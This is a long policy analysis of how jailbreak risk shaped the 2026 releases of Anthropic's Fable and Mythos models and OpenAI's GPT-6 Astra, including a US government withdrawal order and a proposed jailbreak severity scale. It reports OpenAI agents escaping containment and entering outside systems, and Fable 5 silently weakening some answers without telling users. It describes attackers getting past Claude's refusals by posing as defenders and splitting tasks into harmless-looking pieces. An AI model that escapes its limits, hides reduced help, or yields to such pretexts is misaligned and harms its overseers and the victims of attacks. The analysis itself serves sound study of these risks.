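Mythos Preview never became generally available. On June 9, nine weeks after restricting it, Anthropic launched a newer model in two forms. The public got Fable 5 with strong safeguards, while the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so trusted users would get only the abilities their work required.

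Anthropic gave the risk of jailbreaks as one reason for holding the model back. It expected criminals to be motivated to get past the safeguards because the model's abilities would be valuable to them. It waited for safeguards that would make jailbreaks take a lot of time and resources, not for perfect ones.

An outside partner tested Fable 5 with single messages asking for help planning cyberattacks, writing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, whether the partner asked plainly or used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because it used known techniques and gave the attacker no chance to adapt over a conversation. Anthropic launched the model even though the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

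The wait would probably have been longer if Anthropic had insisted on precise safeguards. In biology, for example, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its new models could do scientific work such as predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. So Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad block on biology and chemistry. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

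Anthropic has kept the two forms, releasing Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and limiting direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. Any enterprise customer can still use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, through a security product that runs on it. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### Were there other reasons for the wait?

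Computing costs may have affected the timing. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost 60% less, which made a wide release more practical. Even so, Anthropic expected very high demand and planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, then charge separately for it until the company had enough capacity.

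But Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos Preview, and for what, makes much more sense as a precaution against misuse than as a response to a shortage of computers. It selected organisations responsible for important software and restricted them to security work, whereas it managed demand for Fable 5 by charging for use.

Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an attempt to convince the market that it had the most powerful technology. In the article's view, the split between public and restricted models is reasonable while security teams catch up. The software developer Simon Willison also found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable tradeoff. Developers have since patched the flaws that Anthropic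 described in OpenBSD, the video software and Linux, so the danger was not invented, though Anthropic could still benefit from the attention.

Some of the safeguards also protected Anthropic's competitive position. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the system to tell users when it refused such requests or passed them to another model. Another classifier blocked attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models. Anthropic argues that such copies could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but the classifier would serve its business interests whether or not that is true.

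Anthropic also had commercial reasons to end the wait. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Penn told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. The filing doesn't contradict this, but a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to decide that its safeguards are ready.

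### What delayed GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI slowed work on Astra after a containment failure that did not involve jailbreaks. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents got around their restrictions during internal cybersecurity research, set up unauthorised communication channels and entered systems outside the test environment, including some belonging to Hugging Face. Gonzales (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was not involved. But the incident raised the question of whether OpenAI could safely train and test a model that was even better at hacking.

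| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
| After the incident | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release for two weeks |
| August 7 | It announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | It reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
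| August 28 | It restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | It rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It released Astra |

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. For example, Astra had broken out of a secure browser and run commands on the computer it was running on.

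OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to stop people from misusing the model and to stop the model from taking harmful, unauthorised actions. Jailbreaks matter mainly for preventing misuse, and the refusal training and red-teaming described earlier were part of that work.

To address the second reason, OpenAI isolated its training systems from the internet and from each other, and expanded its monitoring of its models' activity and reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also gave its models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A model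 that passes this test could still be easy for a criminal to jailbreak.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to jailbreaks. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra, and it described the delay only as lasting several weeks. The restarted training run was for later models, so the length of its pause doesn't show how late Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that the breach alone had prompted its new measures, and told reporters it was raising its standards more generally. That explanation is plausible given Astra's rating, but it also puts the company in a better light.

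Commercial motives are a less convincing explanation here than for Mythos Preview. OpenAI said the stricter security had been very costly and had delayed its research, and a pause in training gives competitors time to catch up. The announcements advertised how powerful Astra was, but OpenAI could have done that without pausing.

At launch, the public version of Astra could review code for security problems and write patches but refused more advanced work such as writing demonstration exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 had also begun with a limited preview, though at the government's request.

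### Labs that did not wait

Other developers have released models with weaker safeguards and no publicly reported delay of this kind. Examples include SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply. Releasing a model without a delay is not necessarily careless, because a less capable model may not need one. Anthropic itself sold Opus 4.6 without safeguards that blocked cyber requests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks.

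The release of GLM-5.3 is harder to excuse on those grounds, because the model came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai briefly limited it to security partners before publishing the weights, but this did not produce the kind of protection Anthropic wanted before releasing Fable 5.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow them to respond to competitors like these. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment doesn't increase the overall level of risk. Anthropic promises to wait only while it believes it has a significant lead. Under either policy, a competitor's release could shorten a delay even if the lab's own safeguards had not improved.

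## How have governments held up releases over jailbreaks?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, because officials had heard of a jailbreak. The model stayed offline for almost three weeks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the order was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

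### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, alongside Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for trusted users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private firms took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, for thousands of hours in total.

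Later that week, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it could lose business if the government intervened. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, but Anthropic's timeline mentions only Amazon's.

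The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

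Accounts differ on what led to the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally, and it called the matter a misunderstanding. CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access", which suggests officials had asked it to do so. Anthropic's statement mentions no such request.

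The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Project Glasswing partners, who had it to defend important software. The government let a set of US organisations use it again two weeks later, on June 26. Other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting at the end of the month. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on July 1, 19 days after shutting it down.

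In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks more routine coding requests. Like Fable 5's other classifiers, it passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. So for the requests in Amazon's report, the classifier inconveniences honest users without hindering an attacker much. It is useful mainly if the same technique could also have got Fable 5 to do things that Opus 4.8 can't.

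The Reuters story, CNAS and Anthropic's timeline suggest that Amazon prompted the shutdown. Some accounts, including Hall's, attribute it to Pliny the Liberator's public posts, which may have added to the alarm.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government said little in public beyond citing national security and describing its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", but its concern is easy to infer. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so its safety depended on safeguards that someone had apparently got past within days. Two months earlier, Anthropic had kept a similar model private because it had no safeguards it trusted. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who had little sympathy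 for the company and wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It had already said on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. On June 30 it published fuller tests in which weaker models matched Fable 5. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 matched Fable 5 on the exploit demonstration. The June 12 statement had not mentioned this demonstration, the part of Amazon's report that sounds most like help for an attacker.

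These tests are good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a bypass that turned up easy flaws in one piece of software might turn up harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart and only got into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. To confirm that, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find, and Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include any.

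There is little independent assessment. CNAS considered the severity still contested on June 26. According to Anthropic's post, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't claim this. The newsletter also cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed parts of Amazon's report, in support of Anthropic's view that the work was routine.

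CNAS pointed to another finding that arguably mattered more than Amazon's. Within hours, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to long tasks. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch documents but maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If the government thought a model this capable should not be public while skilled testers could partly jailbreak it, the government had grounds to object on launch day.

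Anthropic's broadest argument was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company this way. The claim is sound if models must have no jailbreaks at all. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find the prompts that get through. A government could still require jailbreaks to be rare, expensive or of little use to an attacker, and some models would pass.

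Some people suspected that the order had little to do with jailbreaks. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is fighting in court. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He called it "simply cartoonish" either way, because the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China but was barring the British from using an American model.

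The government probably had a real security concern, since it lifted its order to Anthropic within three weeks and made a similar request of OpenAI. Bad relations could still have made it harsher with Anthropic, which got a binding order after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before its launch.

### Did the government have the power to do this?

The Commerce Department relied on export rules, which don't fit a chatbot well. Under these rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory probably doesn't cover Fable 5. A foreign user could ask the model for dangerous output, but that output doesn't exist until the model writes it, and the department's export bureau has said that this kind of potential access is not a release of technology.

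The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

Just Security, a legal website, argued that courts would quickly block any permit system for AI models that had no plausible basis in a statute. That may be right, but a company has to decide what to do long before a court rules, and Anthropic took its models down the same evening.

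Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the worst form of licensing, because the government acted after the launch and had no formal tests or agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law by Congress and based on technical facts.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

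The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

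A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a level. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and gets the top score of 4 if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

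The total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

The Log4Shell flaw, public since December 2021, shows how much this rule matters. Suppose one jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, and another found it today.

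| | Found in December 2021 | Found today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on how much work the technique takes | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on who knows the technique | Not scored |
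| Level | Set by the total, but graders may raise it because the flaw is new, critical and in widely used software | CJS-0 |

The model's output is the same in both cases, but today it tells an attacker nothing new.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two simpler examples from Anthropic's draft. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a textbook example of SQL injection, a common way of attacking a website's database, is CJS-0.

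Grading jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for deciding which one to fix first. But a jailbreak's grade can then fall without anyone fixing it, because a rival has released a model that does the same work without a jailbreak. Similarly, when OpenAI assessed GPT-OSS, new Chinese models made its release look less risky.

Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and rank as CJS-0. A sceptic could fairly point out that Anthropic drew up the scale within weeks of the dispute and that it supports the company's side. But the government's position would also be hard to defend on any scale that measured what an attacker gained, unless the government had evidence that the technique could do more than Amazon's report showed. If the two sides had used the scale, they would have had to argue about whether the technique could do more.

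### Has anyone adopted the scale?

It is unclear whether any government or other developer has formally adopted the CJS scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft it, but that does not commit them to using it. Outside the companies, Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber called the four axes a solid foundation but objected that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's live systems by itself than in a customer service chatbot. The criticism is based on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's proposal. For years US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced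 that approach with one based on the circumstances.

The newsletter's author shares Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern about developers grading their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that project and so isn't a neutral judge, but Anthropic and NIST also have representatives among the founding members.

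CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined the CJS scale. Three are close to Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can get hold of the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. This is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack takes many steps.

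CNAS also proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and then choose a response in proportion to the risk. Responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost straight to cutting off access.

### What the US government asks for before release

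On June 2, ten days before the withdrawal, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that was supposed to make such surprises less likely. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies that make such models.

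Under the framework, a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before a limited release, so the public may have to wait longer. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the shorter period a compromise between officials who worry about national security and those who oppose regulation.

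The order does not mention jailbreaks. Its tests measure what a model can do, not how hard its safeguards are to bypass, so a model well over the threshold could be either very safe or very easy to misuse. Anthropic partly filled this gap when Fable 5 returned by promising the government early access to its safeguards and most capable models, staff to help with the testing, and quick notice of any significant jailbreak. These promises cover only Anthropic, which has called for rules that bind all AI companies.

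Section 3 of the order also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. At first, most readers had little reason to doubt this. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written before the action against Fable 5, took the provision as a sign that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI.

That reading looked much weaker by the end of the month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman announced the change as "bad news". According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, OpenAI said it complied because this was the best route to a wider release, but it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration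 had approved the wider release, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

OpenAI didn't say that jailbreaks were the reason for the request, but the 13-day preview gave outside firms more time to attack the safeguards before the public could. The administration let GPT-5.6 launch even though the UK AI Security Institute had kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks of it. That makes the treatment of Fable 5 harder to explain, because Fable 5 had gone offline over a bypass that Anthropic considered narrow.

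The models' abilities may explain the difference. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself, and a weak safeguard matters less on a less dangerous model. But the government published no criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether officials reasoned this way.

### Is this a licensing system?

The definition of a covered frontier model was due by August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Unanswered questions included which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it.

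Adam Conner had made the argument at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the tests, influences who gets a model early and has a say in when the public gets it. He adds that other companies, having seen what happened to Anthropic, can hardly treat the government's requests as optional. The Center is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, had already reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

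The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited for approval, but it fits Fable 5 less well because that model was already on sale when it was recalled. A normal licensing system tells applicants what they have to do to get a licence, whereas Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which is closer to what happened in June. Two cases in one month are also not much evidence of a lasting system.

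The secrecy is a serious problem whichever name is right. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, and nobody outside would know. He concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would also help companies that expect jailbreaks, because they can't prepare safeguards to meet a standard they have never seen.

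The companies have since accepted further voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and it isn't yet clear whether they will cover resistance to jailbreaks.

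### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with AI companies and cannot stop a launch. Its influence comes from finding jailbreaks that the companies then want to fix. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and Anthropic launched Fable 5 without waiting for the institute to confirm that their safeguards held.

American restrictions could also hinder this work. The June 12 order covered every foreign national, so it would have shut out the Institute's British staff even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret US framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the US would lose the help of the testers who have found many of the most serious jailbreaks.

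The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Neither the Act nor the code sets how much time or money an attacker should need to jailbreak a model, and developers don't need approval before each release. But the Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model, so European officials would not have to use export law, as the Commerce Department did.

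## Is it better to harden a model for longer or release it sooner?

A delay is worthwhile if the model would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere and the lab couldn't fix its safeguards quickly enough after release. Claude Mythos Preview probably met both conditions in April 2026, so Anthropic was right to restrict it. Most models don't meet them. For those, a lab that has already fixed the known weaknesses usually does better to release the model with overly strict safeguards and relax them later.

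### A worked example

Waiting is useful because of the harm it prevents. The amount depends on how dangerous the model is, how much harder the extra work makes an attack, and whether attackers can use another model instead. Waiting also costs users whatever they would have done with the model in the meantime, which includes defending computers against attack. Put together,

net benefit of waiting = (1 − *s*) × (*H*₀ − *H*₁) − *w* × *V*

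Here *H*₀ is the expected harm if the lab releases today, and *H*₁ is the expected harm if it waits. *s* is the share of the harm that attackers would cause anyway with other models, *w* is the length of the delay in weeks, and *V* is the value of a week's use of the model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a lab could spend four more weeks on a model's safeguards before releasing it. Attackers who get past the current safeguards would do $50 million of damage a week. The extra work would cut this to $10 million by making attacks more expensive. Honest users would gain $60 million a week from the model. After 20 weeks, attackers would be able to download an equally capable model, so the lab's decision would no longer matter.

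If the lab releases today and never improves its safeguards, the damage is 20 × $50 million, or $1,000 million. If it waits, the damage is 16 × $10 million, or $160 million. Waiting prevents $840 million of damage and costs 4 × $60 million, or $240 million, in lost use. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption | Damage averted by waiting | Use lost by waiting | Better choice |
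|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards never improve after release | $840 million | $240 million | Wait |
| As above, but attackers could do 80% of the damage with another model | $168 million | $240 million | Release |
| No other model will do, but the lab makes the same improvement within four weeks of release | $200 million | $240 million | Release |
| As in the row above, plus a small chance of a $100 billion disaster | $600 million | $240 million | Wait |

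Waiting stops being worthwhile once attackers could do about 71% of the damage using substitutes for this model. The result also depends on how much the extra work reduces the damage. If four weeks of work cut the weekly damage only to $48 million, waiting would avert $232 million in the first row, which is less than it would cost.

If the lab would improve its safeguards equally fast before or after release, waiting prevents only the damage that attackers would do in those four weeks. Releasing now is then better if a week of use is worth more than a week of damage under today's safeguards, as it is here ($60 million against $50 million). But if the same work took more than five weeks after release, perhaps because staff were busy with urgent patches, waiting would be better again.

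The last row assumes a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each week under today's safeguards and a 1-in-10,000 chance under the improved ones, which is enough to reverse the answer. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so two people who agree on everything else can reasonably disagree about whether to release.

### What have attackers done with released models?

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in September 2025 that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as security staff doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks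 that looked harmless individually.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. That figure doesn't measure how much Claude added to what the group could already do. A well-funded state group could have managed some of these intrusions without Claude, and nobody outside the group knows how many. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

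Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises four of the hacking cases.

| Attackers | What they did | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole email from at least eight | Building tools, running parts of the intrusions, and altering malware whenever security products detected it |
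| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stole customer data for extortion, including more than a terabyte from one technology provider | Nearly all the work in one theft, which took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and broke into several | Searching for unknown software flaws around the clock, with more than a dozen possible finds in one month |
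| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political and related targets | Writing an exploit, and building a site where people could look up the victims by name |

Anthropic says none of these operations depended on a completely new kind of attack. The hackers used stolen passwords, exploited unpatched systems and sent fake emails, as hackers did before AI. Claude let one person or a small group do work that previously needed a team, and do it much faster.

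Some of these cases didn't involve jailbreaks. Some attackers used Claude through access stolen from customers, and some of the models available at the time, such as Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Only one of Anthropic's cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt to copy Claude's abilities. This is what one would expect if Fable 5's stronger safeguards worked, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

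AI's contribution to hacking seems to have grown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive abilities. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit it had seen that it believed attackers had developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. Their own mistakes probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and users of the tool now have a patch. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

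*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, the clearest sign of a high-risk attacker. The share that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratings measure how worrying the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

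Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies describing misuse of their own products. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, instead used records of AI conversations that attackers had left on their own computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Most attackers told the model they had permission, and it complied. In one case a model objected to helping someone who ran attacks to knock websites offline, but only after that person had built the tools. The results depended largely on the attacker's skill, and novices ended up with crude programs they could barely improve.

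The Talos sample contains only attackers careless enough to leave records, so it may not be typical. But it suggests that many attackers never needed the sophisticated jailbreaks that expert testers spend hours developing. It is still unclear how much of the damage attackers would have done without AI, which is what a lab would most want to know before deciding on a delay.

### The case for waiting

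Patching a jailbreak doesn't undo the harm someone has already done with it. The Russian-speaking group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa, and a new classifier won't recover them. Attackers can also move faster than labs. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, whereas Anthropic took almost three weeks in June to train a new classifier and restore Fable 5. Misuse in biology could do much more harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company found in its own assessments that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon.

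Supporters of early release can reply that delays also cause irreversible harm. For example, criminals might steal a hospital's patient records through a flaw that the hospital would have found first if it had had the model. This is a good reply in cybersecurity, where the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, but it is weaker for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

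Waiting also gives defenders time if they have the model while attackers don't, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the update, it stays fixed, so even a few weeks' head start permanently removes some targets. In biology, a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so a short delay is useful mainly for improving the model's safeguards.

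A delay is easiest to justify when the lab spends it on simple fixes that other companies already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. FAR.AI has turned those defences into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI could jailbreak for $58, fell far short of that standard. A few more weeks of work on Grok 4.5 would probably have prevented much more misuse than the same time spent on Fable 5.

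Hardening a model has diminishing returns once the known problems are fixed. In the earlier illustration, doubling the hours of testing reduced first-day discoveries by only a little over a third. A lab should therefore finish the known fixes before release, but it can't wait until nobody can find anything new.

### The case for releasing

Real users show a lab problems that its testers missed. Anthropic, for example, updated its classifiers after studying the 832 banned accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refused fewer requests, in tests that included difficult requests from real use. False positives are especially hard to predict before release, because testers can't think of every innocent question that millions of people will ask.

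But some of these lessons come from attacks that harm other people. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's systems detected the hackers only because the attack went on for so long. A lab can also learn from a less dangerous model, as Anthropic did when it tried its cyber safeguards on an Opus model before Fable 5. Early release is most useful for learning about ordinary users, since a lab can learn about some attacks by paying experts to attempt them.

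Fast patches and bans strengthen the case for releasing a model sooner, although determined users come back after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Some of the platform's users were planning research that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator regained access within days.

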